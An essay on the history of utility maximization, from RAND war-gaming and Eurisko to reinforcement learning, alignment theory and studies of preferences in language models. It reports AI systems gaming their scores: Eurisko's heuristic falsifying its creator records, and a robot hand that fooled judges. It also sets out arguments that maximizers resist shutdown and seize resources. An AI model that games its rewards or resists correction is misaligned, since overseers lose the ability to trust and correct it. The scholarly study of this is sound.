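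The Harvard Crimson's *The Trouble With Vietnam*, published in 1982, blamed McNamara's systems analysis for a war in which making the numbers look better became the chief objective. But in May 1967 Enthoven had told McNamara that the enemy started the shooting in over 90% of company-sized fights. The enemy could therefore limit its losses by fighting less often, and more American troops would not make attrition work. In *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith wrote that their office had never had a major role in the war. The memorandum is better evidence in the analysts' defence than the book, because Enthoven wrote it before people were assigning blame for a defeat. The defence is weaker for the hamlet ratings, because NARA, the US National Archives, attributes that system to Enthoven's old office under its later name, acting on the Secretary of Defense's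 instructions.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, criticized his own field for its part in the war. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he wrote that officers who had no idea how their computers worked had in effect let them decide which hamlets to bomb and which areas had enough Viet Cong to count as free-fire zones. He also described how the Pentagon used computers to produce false records that hid the bombing of Cambodia, and how officials trusted those records because they came from a computer.

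In the Cambodian case, people decided to lie and had the computer print the lie. This supports Weizenbaum's main fear, that computers would let people avoid responsibility for their actions. His claim that computers chose targets is harder to accept as it stands, because someone had to decide how many Viet Cong justified a free-fire zone before any program could apply the rule.

### The RAND Strategy Assessment Center

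In April 1980 RAND began work on programs that would make the decisions of national leaders in simulated wars. The Defense Department had asked for a new way to study nuclear strategy because its analysts thought existing studies reduced war to stereotyped missile exchanges and ignored how differently Soviet leaders might think. Games with human players were richer but too slow to repeat often. RAND's solution, described in *The Rand Strategy Assessment Center* (Davis and Winnefeld, 1983), was to keep the structure of a war game but replace the teams with programs.

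Red Agent played the Soviet Union and Blue Agent the United States. Scenario Agent modeled what other countries would do, such as whether they would let a superpower use their bases. Force Agent tracked military forces worldwide and calculated the results of battles. A game took perhaps 10 to 30 superpower moves, and an analyst could then change one assumption and rerun the game.

RAND demonstrated the first Red Agent in January 1981. According to Davis (1984), in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming*, the program represented a situation with 15 numbers for attributes such as the location and level of the conflict. It then found the nearest situation in its memory and took the action that somebody had prescribed for that situation.

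The "nearest" stored situation depended on how the programmers had scaled different kinds of quantities. A simpler, hypothetical Red might use only two numbers, the level of fighting and the number of countries mobilizing, which now stand at 3 and 2. One stored situation, (3, 5), is paired with waiting, and another, (5, 2), with attacking. Their distances from the present are 3 and 2, so Red attacks. If a programmer doubles the scale for the level of fighting, the distances become 3 and 4, so Red becomes less aggressive and waits, although no instruction about aggression has changed.

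Later versions worked from war plans and if-then rules. Red followed its plan until events went beyond limits written into the plan, then chose another. It tested the new plan by playing a game within the game, using its own model of Blue. The designers allowed this model to be wrong so that Red could misjudge how Blue would respond, as a real government might.

RAND still had to choose Red's goals. Experts disagreed about Soviet leaders, so RAND wrote several versions of Red, called Ivans, and several of Blue, called Sams. It described each Ivan by nine traits, including his ambitions (adventuristic, opportunistic or conservative) and his willingness to accept major losses (low, moderate or high). If American forces went on worldwide alert, the reckless Ivan 1 might take it as a sign of timidity and press on, while Ivan 2 might be alarmed and change his plans. The traits allow 13,122 different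 Ivans, but the version of the program released by 1988 had only two Soviet leaderships and two American ones.

*A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games* (Davis, Bankes and Kahan, 1986) described how to write a model of a national leader. The analyst began with a short essay on the leader's view of the world, values and temperament, then filled in a checklist on topics such as the use of nuclear weapons. The analyst next roughly sketched the choices the leader would face, and finally wrote a very large number of rules. Under one rule, an Ivan, or model of a Soviet leader, treated NATO mobilization as warning of a conventional war in Europe.

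These leaders had an opponent, but their goals were not zero-sum. Davis and Winnefeld noted that one side's objectives are rarely just the opposite of the other's. The leaders also mostly had no quantity to maximize. Davis wanted to discard optimizing models based on "simple-minded images of war". He thought the agents should be able to maximize expected utility, but he also had them satisfice, accepting a plan that was good enough. He cited Simon's work and said that Simon had profoundly affected how people think about problems. His citation documents a link between Simon's criticism of maximization and RAND's most ambitious automated war game.

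The designers acknowledged its weaknesses. Davis and Williams wrote in *Improving the Military Content of Strategy Analysis Using Automated War Games* (1982) that no model could reliably measure leadership or morale. Most programs of this kind copied the rules of human experts, but, as Davis pointed out, nobody had ever fought a nuclear war. In 1986, Davis and colleagues still wanted rules that took more account of the pace of events and each side's view of the other.

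The most detailed outside criticism came from the Naval Postgraduate School, which had installed the system. Channell (1988), in *Problems in Modeling Navies*, called it impressive but found that it gave both sides nearly perfect intelligence, although much of naval warfare consists of finding the enemy. It barely accounted for weather at sea and treated the whole northeast Atlantic as a single area. The Pentagon's Joint Staff was more satisfied, and Howe, Shlapak and Jones (1991), in *Adapting the RAND Strategy Assessment System to Force Assessment Studies*, reported that the system proved valuable for many of the staff's assessments.

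Several Ivans were better than one because an analyst could see when a conclusion depended on a guess about Soviet temperament. Davis (1989) also found, in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, that the rigour of writing the rules could change how people saw escalation. But Americans wrote every Ivan, so they could all share the same mistake, as the Soviet team in the Cold War Game could. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and no war had tested the Ivans.

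### Eurisko's fleets

The Ivans could revise their plans, but only by rules that people had written. Douglas Lenat, an assistant professor at Stanford, wanted a program that could write new rules for itself. Davis cited a book on expert systems that Lenat had co-edited. The citation connects Lenat to the RAND project but doesn't show that his program, Eurisko, influenced it.

Lenat's earlier program, AM, had started from 115 concepts in set theory and reached arithmetic and prime numbers. The share of its ideas that were any good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Lenat concluded that its heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search, suited sets better than numbers. He designed Eurisko to alter and test its own heuristics.

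Lenat tried Eurisko on a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player designs a fleet of warships with a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. Designing a single ship involves some fifty factors, so no computer could try every fleet. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how Lenat gave the program 146 concepts, such as Acceleration and Energy Gun, each with a "worth" of up to 1,000. Eurisko designed fleets, made them fight, studied the results and adjusted both the ships and the worths. Energy guns started at 500 and fell to 100 after the program found how easily armour stopped them. Its changes were random at first, but it gradually derived new heuristics from the battles, for example that more ships and thicker armour were better.

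After about 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. A listing by collins355 in *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* shows 75 identical missile ships in the main line. Most other players brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships with one enormous gun each. In the first match, Eurisko's fleet destroyed 19 of the opponent's 20 ships and won with 46 of its own left. It also had a tiny unarmed ship that was almost impossible to hit, an idea from a simulated battle in which a lifeboat had survived round after round. Lenat won the 1981 championship easily.

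The fleet exploited a difference between the game and a war, since the game had no penalty for losing crews and a player who won with one ship left had still won. According to the forum listing, each of the main ships carried 131 people, so losing 50 ships would have killed about 6,500. RAND's bomber study had also favoured large numbers of cheap craft and given their crews' lives no weight. This is only a resemblance, and nothing suggests that Lenat knew of the study.

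The organizers changed the rules for 1982 and published them only about a week before the tournament. Lenat said a week would not have been enough for the original search, but Eurisko's general heuristics still worked under the new rules, and he won again. By his account, the changes created more loopholes than they closed. In one, a damaged ship fired on itself and sank so that it would not slow the fleet. A program could arrive at such an idea through one of his heuristics, which was to take an interesting operation on two things of the same kind and study what happens when both are the same thing. Applied to one ship firing on another, it gives a ship that fires on itself. The organizers then told Lenat they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983, and he withdrew.

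Lenat never claimed that Eurisko had won alone. Each morning he read the night's results, encouraged promising ideas and removed mistakes. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won without the other. A commenter in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thinks even 40% is probably too generous, since Lenat was promoting his software. For decades outsiders had no code to check. Lenat's memory was unreliable too. In 2009 he told *The New Yorker* that the ships had "absolutely no defense", but both Johnson's article and the forum listing describe heavy armour. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence of what a program could do by itself in 1981, but better evidence that people and programs trying to win will use whatever the rules permit.

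In another episode, Eurisko exploited its own scoring system without help from Lenat. The program recorded which heuristic had created each concept, in a slot labelled "My Creator", and rated heuristics partly by what they had produced. Johnson reports that during one run, Lenat noticed that the worth of a new heuristic kept rising. The heuristic was finding the concepts with the highest worth and putting its own name in their creator slots, though it had discovered nothing itself. Lenat later wrote that this sort of trick was hard to prevent because the program could change any safeguard in its own code. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the program could not change.

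Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI risk, described Eurisko in 2008 as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving program anyone had built, and asked why its improvement had petered out. In a list of game-playing programs in *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom rated it superhuman in collaboration with a human player, which fairly reflects Lenat's 60/40 split.

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, included both the fleets and the name-stealing heuristic in her 2018 list of AI systems that satisfied their stated objective but not its purpose. Her entry for the fleets describes the ships as defenceless, as Lenat did in 2009. The heuristic is closer to what researchers now call reward hacking, because it raised its own score by falsifying the record, much as officers in Vietnam had done with the body count. The fleets beat real opponents under rules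 that everyone had agreed to.

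## Reinforcement learning and early alignment theory, 1988–2016

Eurisko learned from scores, but Lenat could not prove that its learning would succeed. By 1989 Chris Watkins, at the Philips research laboratory in Surrey, had sketched such a proof for a much simpler learning program. He combined equations from RAND with a question about how animals learn.

### From Bellman to Q-learning

In 1960 Ronald Howard of MIT published policy iteration, a method for solving Bellman's equation, which defines the value of the best policy. The method alternates between calculating the value of the current policy and switching to any action that would do better. The commander who always rests his aircraft gets a value of 40. He would get about 44 by flying once and then going back to resting, so he switches to flying. Resting for a turn would then lower the value, so the method stops.

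Howard's commander has to know the odds of damage before he can calculate anything, but Watkins found a method that doesn't need them. In *Turing Award 2025*, a note on the history of the field, he recalled attending a workshop in California in 1987 and asking a speaker whether he had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done". Richard Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some papers, including one from 1983 about a program that learned to balance a pole. Watkins admired the algorithm but couldn't see why it worked. He found a theory in the company library, in *Applied Dynamic Programming*, which Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus published in 1962.

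Bellman and Dreyfus assumed that the odds were known. Watkins asked what a small animal could learn if it lived inside a Markov decision process and had to discover them. His answer, Q-learning, keeps an estimate, *Q*, of the value of each action in each state. After every action the program adjusts one estimate:

new *Q* = old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next state − old *Q*)

Here α sets the size of the adjustment and γ is the discount, 0.9 for the aircraft. Suppose the estimates are 60 for flying a ready aircraft, 58 for resting it and 54 for repairing a damaged one, and α is 0.1. The commander flies, earns 10, and comes back damaged. This flight gives a value of 10 + 0.9 × 54 = 58.6, so the estimate for flying falls from 60 to 59.86. A safe return would have given 64 and raised the estimate to 60.4. Over many flights the estimate rises toward the true value of about 69, although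 the program is never given the odds. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates reach the right values if the program keeps trying every action in every state and makes its adjustments gradually smaller.

Watkins's link to RAND is unusually well documented, because *Applied Dynamic Programming* was a RAND study and he remembers taking his framework from it. But his thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989), starts from biology. Ecologists were already using dynamic programming to calculate how an animal ought to behave, and Watkins thought it implausible that animals made these calculations themselves. He took from RAND the mathematics of maximizing a sum of rewards, which did not assume an enemy.

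### The law of effect

The idea of learning from reward is older than RAND. In 1911 the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in his law of effect that an animal becomes more likely to repeat an action in a given situation if satisfaction follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. Turing applied the idea to machines in 1948, several years before Bellman's first article on dynamic programming. His "pleasure-pain system" tried actions at random, kept them after a pleasure signal and cancelled them after a pain signal.

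The Air Force also supported this line of work. Barto (2019) recalled in *Reinforcement Learning* that he and Sutton came to the subject through a late-1970s project to assess a theory by Harry Klopf, a senior Air Force scientist who thought that each neuron in the brain seeks its own form of pleasure and avoids its own form of pain. A shared sponsor is weak evidence that ideas passed between fields, and Barto gives a good reason to discount it here. Samuel's checkers program and Bellman's equations both improve an estimate by moving it toward a later one, but Barto found no reference to either man in the other's publications. He suspects that early AI researchers had too little contact with people in operations research.

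Barto also distinguishes between learning from rewards and learning by correcting errors. Wiener could measure his predictor's error by comparing its forecast with where the plane went. A reward only rates what the program did, without showing what it should have done. This makes rewards useful when nobody knows the right action, but it also means that whoever sets the reward may not foresee which actions will earn it.

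Gerald Tesauro's 1992 backgammon program showed that the learning method could handle very large problems. Backgammon, as Tesauro represented it, has about 10<sup>20</sup> positions, and Barto's group estimated that a single pass through them by Bellman's method would take over 1,000 years. Tesauro's program played more than a million games against itself and became nearly as good as the best human players. The learning method itself did not require an opponent, and Barto's student Robert Crites soon applied it to elevator control.

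Findings in neuroscience are another reason not to treat reinforcement learning as merely a Cold War habit. Experiments from the late 1980s onward found that dopamine neurons fire strongly when a reward is unexpected, which resembles how the error term in these algorithms behaves. The algorithms came first, and their inventors knew nothing about the neurons. But the parallel concerns how animals learn, and it doesn't show that everything an animal or a person wants is a single quantity.

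### The reward hypothesis

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal or purpose amounts to collecting as much reward as possible on average. The reward is a scalar, meaning a single number, which the agent receives after each step. What counts is the total over time, not just the next reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for this to be true. They treated a goal as a set of preferences between histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. The preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions and also a fifth. If the same event *t* comes before two different histories, it may weaken the preference between them by a factor γ(*t*), but it may not reverse it. When all five conditions hold, every event has a reward *r*(*t*), and the utility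 of *t* followed by a history *h* is

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*)*u*(*h*).

A man who prefers eggs the day after porridge, and porridge the day after eggs, violates the fifth condition because the first meal reverses his preference about the second. Fixed rewards for eggs and porridge can't produce this pattern, but this is easy to fix by letting the reward depend on yesterday's breakfast as well as today's.

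Goals with limits are a more serious problem for the hypothesis. Suppose a planner wants as many bombers as possible to get through but allows an average of no more than 100 deaths. Plan A gets 50 planes through with 100 deaths, and plan B gets 80 through with 140, so he must prefer A. If he instead has to choose between a coin toss that leads to plan A or staying at home and one that leads to plan B or staying at home, his preference reverses. The toss with A averages 25 planes and 50 deaths, and the toss with B averages 40 planes and 70 deaths. Both are within the limit, so he prefers the toss with B. This reversal violates the independence axiom, and Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that goals with such limits fall outside the hypothesis. An engineer can approximate the limit with a penalty for each death, but setting the penalty requires deciding how many bombers a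 life is worth, a figure Hitch and McKean did not have.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) presents its theory of reward as an extension of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory. Bowling and colleagues cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's book and a 1953 RAND report by Melvin Hausner, who dropped the continuity condition and so allowed utilities with several dimensions. RAND therefore also produced alternatives to a single scale of utility.

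Other critics think the single scale is the problem. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward excludes goals whose parts a person cannot compare or trade against each other, and recommends being open to other ways of describing goals. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) answers Sutton, David Silver and two colleagues, who had proposed that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence and noted that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. But somebody has to choose the weights, which was Hirshleifer's complaint about dollars, planes and crews.

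### Rational agents in the textbooks

AI researchers defined rationality in terms of goals before they adopted expected utility. McCarthy in 1958, and Newell in 1981, held that an agent should take any action that it believes is guaranteed to achieve one of its goals. This rule suits a program that proves theorems, but it doesn't help when no action is guaranteed to succeed. During the 1980s Judea Pearl and others developed practical ways for programs to calculate with probabilities, and expected utility was an obvious rule for acting on the results. The standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, first published in 1995, defines a rational agent as one that does whatever it expects will maximize its measure of performance.

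Twenty years later, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) called expected utility the de facto theory of rationality in AI, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and the textbook. These citations document a link to the theorem, but not to RAND's use of it.

Russell himself thought the definition was too strict. No real machine can always choose the best action, because choosing takes time. Russell and Subramanian wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that a chess program may be sure to find the right move but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. I. J. Good had suggested taking deliberation time into account, but deciding how long to deliberate can be harder than the original decision.

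They proposed bounded optimality instead. Let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be how well program *l* performs on machine *M* in environment *E*. The bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest *V* among the programs *M* can run. Suppose letters reach a sorting machine once a second. One program takes two seconds per letter and reads 99% of addresses correctly, so it misses every other letter and sorts 49.5% of the mail. Another takes half a second and reads 90% correctly, so it sorts 90%. The less accurate program is optimal for this machine, but the more accurate one would be optimal on a machine twice as fast.

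Russell and Subramanian credited Simon with pointing out the limits of real decision-makers, but found that satisficing offered no general way to design an agent. Their own proposal still involves maximizing, but the designer does it by choosing the best program, instead of the machine doing it by choosing the best action. The chosen program may run entirely on rules of thumb. This change can also alter what counts as rational in a contest. With unlimited reasoning, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma of fixed length should always defect, and Nash agreed that this applied to Flood and Dresher's trial. But Russell and Subramanian cited a 1985 theorem by Abraham Neyman that programs with limited memory can have an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate.

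### Drives and money pumps

Alignment theory began with the question of what a maximizer would do if it became much more capable. In March 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a ten-minute talk on the subject, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). His example was a robot that values only winning at chess. Such a robot will resist being turned off, because it wins no games while it is off. It will try to acquire more computers and energy, because they help it win, and it will protect its utility function, because a robot that came to value something else would win fewer games. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, and nobody has to program them. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that a system acts on these drives unless something explicitly contradicts them.

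To explain why advanced machines would have utility functions at all, Omohundro turned to von Neumann's theorem and to the costs of violating it. He imagined someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis. Call the cities A, B and C, and let each trip cost $100. The traveller starts in A with $900:

1. She prefers C to A, so she pays $100 to go to C.
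2. She prefers B to C, so she pays $100 to go to B.
3. She prefers A to B, so she pays $100 to go to A.

She is back where she began, but she now has $600 and the same reasons to go around again. Two more circuits will leave her with nothing. No utility function fits her preferences because they form a cycle, as the three departments' combined preferences did in Arrow's paradox.

Philosophers use the term "money pump" for a case in which a trader profits by selling a series of swaps to someone with circular preferences. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published a version in 1955, in which a professor pays to exchange one job offer for another. McKinsey, who had also written RAND's textbook on game theory, connects the money pump to Cold War research. Omohundro names von Neumann in his talk, but not these three.

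Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case for coherence more fully in a 2016 talk at Stanford, using the example of a hospital that refuses to put a price on life. Suppose the hospital spends $2 million to save one patient but turns down a treatment in another ward that would save a patient for $500,000. It could save four people instead of one by moving the money. To avoid such waste, it has to act as if a life had the same price everywhere. RAND's six economists had made nearly the same point about planes and crews in 1951, but anyone who compares the two wards will reach the same conclusion, so the similarity is not evidence that Yudkowsky took the idea from them.

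Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in 2012, with two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will seek many of the same means, such as survival and resources. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* presents this second thesis as a defence of Omohundro's idea. Bostrom's argument depends less on the utility theorem than Omohundro's does, because even an agent with rough and changing preferences can usually use more resources.

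### From avoiding losses to pursuing a goal

A money pump shows that circular preferences can be expensive, but it takes several more steps to conclude that a machine will pursue one goal relentlessly. The traveller loses her money only if she never looks ahead, and she could avoid the loss by staying at home, without changing her preferences. Even removing the circularity satisfies only one of the theorem's four conditions.

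The biggest gap is that any behaviour, even that of Taylor's falling brick, fits some utility function. In 2018 the alignment researcher Rohin Shah described a robot that only twitches. If every history in which it twitches at each step has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0, the robot maximizes expected utility. Nobody can drain its money through a series of trades, and it never seizes a computer. So we can't use the theorem to tell dangerous machines from harmless ones.

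Defenders of the argument reply that nobody will pay for a twitching robot. People build machines to get results, such as profits or proofs, and more resources usually help with those. Modest goals are not automatically safe either. Bostrom imagined a machine built to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so if it maximizes the probability of success, it can always raise that probability by building more equipment and counting again.

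This is a good reply, but it depends on what developers build and what training produces, which no theorem about consistent preferences can settle. Omohundro had assumed much of the answer at the start of his talk by defining an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. His drives follow from that definition even without the money-pump argument.

A second objection concerns completeness, the condition that an agent can always rank two options or call them equally good. Suppose a woman can't rank a nursing job against a flying job, even when the nursing job comes with a $1,000 bonus. If she has the nursing job with the bonus, she may be willing to swap it for the flying job, and then swap that for the nursing job without the bonus, which leaves her $1,000 worse off. She can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already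 given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley used a rule of this kind in 2023 to argue that avoiding sure losses doesn't require complete preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such an agent can often gain by committing itself in advance, and that these commitments gradually fill the gaps in its preferences. They may be right that the gaps would close over time, but their argument depends on the advantages of commitment, and the threat of a sure loss doesn't establish it.

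Omohundro also expected rivals to find an agent's inconsistencies and take its money, and he thought this pressure makes agents more rational. He allowed an exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, to his rule that machines will preserve their utility functions. A machine in a conflict might adopt a taste for revenge and reveal it to deter attack. Schelling had analysed commitments like this in 1960, but the talk doesn't cite him, so the link is only a resemblance. The basic drives don't depend on an opponent, since the chess robot would want more computers even if nobody were trying to exploit it.

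### Assistance games

Russell responded to the danger by keeping the utility function but leaving the machine uncertain about what the function contains. His 2016 paper with Hadfield-Menell and two colleagues, which opens with Wiener's sentence about purpose, describes what Russell later called an assistance game. A person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The machine starts with probabilities for what the function might be and revises them by observing what the person does.

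Ortega and colleagues show how small the change is on paper. If *x* is the agent's choice, *y* is the other player's and *U* is the agent's utility, the agent should solve one of these problems:

against an enemy: max over *x* of [min over *y* of *U*(*x*, *y*)]
with a friend: max over *x* of [max over *y* of *U*(*x*, *y*)]

If both players in the raid on North and South wanted the attack to succeed, the defender would leave North unguarded and the attacker would strike there every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of an average of 4/3. An assistance game is harder because the machine isn't given the payoff table.

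In another paper that year, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues argued that this uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept being switched off. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −8. Acting at once has an average value of 2.8, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the machine waits for the person to decide, and the person switches it off only in the bad case, the average is 6. Waiting is still better as long as the person makes the wrong decision less than about 35% of the time.

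The machine's incentive to accept shutdown disappears once it is certain what the person wants, even if it is mistaken. In 2017 Ryan Carey showed that such a machine may ignore an order to shut down if its designers have made errors in its model of the person's rewards. Designers of an assistance game therefore don't have to write the correct objective, but they must write a range of possible objectives that includes it.

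Assistance games do not treat the other player as an opponent, but they still share some mathematics with Cold War research. In 1955 the economist Jacob Marschak, of the Cowles Commission, published a theory of teams, whose members share one payoff but have different information. Assistance games have the same structure, though this does not show that Marschak's work influenced them. The basic game has only one person. A machine that serves several people needs some way to combine their rewards, which raises the question that Helmer put to Arrow about countries.

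## Utility maximization in alignment work, 2016–2026

Assistance games assume that a reward function can represent what a person wants and that a good machine would maximize it. Alignment researchers often add that an advanced AI will end up maximizing something even if nobody designs it to. These are three logically independent claims: that a utility function can represent people's values, that advanced AI will act as a maximizer, and that it should. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls the approach built on such ideas "preferentist" and argues that it dominates alignment theory and practice.

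### Learning a score from comparisons

A developer who wants helpful answers from a language model can't write a formula for helpfulness. It is easier to show people two answers and ask which is better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used comparisons like this to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip, and the robot learned the move from about 900 of these choices.

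The usual method gives each option a score and assumes that people's choices depend on the difference between the scores. If A scores *a* and B scores *b*, the chance that a judge prefers A is

e<sup>*a*</sup>/(e<sup>*a*</sup> + e<sup>*b*</sup>).

Suppose 75 of 100 judges prefer answer A to answer B. The odds are 3 to 1, so the best-fitting scores are 1.1 apart, because e<sup>1.1</sup> is about 3. If 75 of 100 also prefer B to a third answer, C, then C scores another 1.1 lower. A is now 2.2 above C, and the formula predicts that 90 of 100 judges will prefer A to C. Adding 10 to every score would not change these predictions. Developers use many choices like these to train a reward model, a program that predicts the scores of answers nobody has judged. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

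The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the Bradley-Terry formula in 1929, before RAND existed, as a way to rate chess players. It is named after the two statisticians who rediscovered it in 1952. Tan and colleagues connect its use in AI to rational choice theory and cite von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. This is another documented link to the theorem, but not to RAND.

When a system learns from comparisons, developers don't have to write the objective themselves, the step that Paxson's team got wrong. But the score only measures what judges approve of. In one of the 2017 experiments, a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people watching.

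The formula also treats every departure from a person's best choice as random noise. Tan and colleagues object that people depart from it in systematic ways, and cite Simon on satisficing as evidence. They also report Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's 2018 proof that it's impossible to distinguish what people want from how well they pursue it by looking only at their choices. For example, a chess player's moves fit the theory that she wants to win and plays well just as closely as the theory that she wants to lose and reliably picks the wrong move for that goal. People easily rule out the second theory, but only because they already know something about chess players.

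Even a perfect ranking of someone's preferences leaves out the reasons for them. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who puts a career before relationships. The choice looks the same whether it comes from ambition or social pressure, but a good adviser would respond differently to each.

Some programs now use a language model to estimate what a person would pay for things, instead of asking her. If the model estimates $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that she would need $10 to swap the lamp for the clock. Ford, Bahk and colleagues tested for this kind of consistency in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarize the models' answers.

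### Many judges and one score

Reward models usually pool the judgments of many people, which brings back Arrow's problem of combining several rankings into one. In the example of the air force, treasury and foreign ministry, the majority votes went in a circle, with each policy beating one rival by two votes to one and losing to the other by the same margin. The best-fitting scores for the three policies are therefore equal, and the formula predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair actually splits two to one. The equal scores hide the disagreement among the three voters, which remains unresolved.

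Pooling judges' comparisons can mislead even when majority preferences do not form a cycle. Suppose three of five judges rank answer A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A last. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, and B beats C by 5 to 0. If the developer collects every comparison equally often, answers with more total wins get higher scores. B has seven wins and A has six, so B scores higher, although most judges prefer A to either alternative. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. This violates Arrow's condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two.

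In 2024 Vincent Conitzer, Stuart Russell and colleagues argued that developers should use social choice theory to decide whose judgments to collect, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. That year Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the standard way of fitting scores to such judgments fails basic conditions for a fair voting rule, and designed rules that meet them.

In 2023 Rémi Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a more radical proposal that does without scores. They described training as a constant-sum game between two models, each trained to produce the answer that judges prefer. The solution is a way of answering that no rival can beat more than half the time, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. For the five judges, the solution is always to give A. For the three departments, it is to choose each policy a third of the time, which may be acceptable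 for a chatbot but is less suitable for buying bombers. The mathematics is the same as in RAND's duels, but the opponent is only a rival answer, and the method doesn't assume that the judges are in conflict with the machine.

### Utility functions in language models

Experiments can partly answer whether advanced AI acts as a maximizer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made 23 language models choose one outcome from each pair they were shown. They presented each pair in both orders to cancel any bias toward the first option, and then fitted a utility to each outcome.

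More capable models gave more consistent answers. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models the figure was below 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility, the average utility of its possible results. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models picked the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

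Mazeika and colleagues found some alarming preferences, calculating that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They fitted a curve, *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* is 1 for two countries and *b* is 2.3 lower for one of them, saving ten lives there has the same utility as saving one life in the other. Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest gap in utility becomes a large ratio of lives. The same study found that larger models strongly disfavoured outcomes that gave an AI coercive power.

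In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o but let it answer that it had no preference, which it did for every pair. When they removed the neutral answer, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. This makes it hard to believe that GPT-4o places a settled value on an American life. But it doesn't show that the hierarchy is meaningless, because a model could have learned to give the polite answer whenever one is available, as a person might. The result also doesn't bear on the consistency of the other preferences, since indifference is compatible with a utility function.

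Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, challenged the assumption that a model's preferences are consistent. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, city populations, the half-lives of isotopes and people whom a runaway car might kill. In one case a model sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. A single ranking with random noise could not explain how common such cycles were. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. The paper cites Condorcet's voting paradox as a parallel, and on this view a model resembles a group whose members rank the options differently more than it resembles a single decision-maker.

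The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A model can have consistent preferences about most of 500 very different outcomes and still have circular preferences among 50 similar ones. The models in the later study were also fairly small, and for Gemma 4 31B, one of the larger ones, a single ranking was enough to describe its choices in three of the four tasks.

A model's ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what it does, even when the ranking is consistent. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake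 preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try hard produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so they had room to improve.

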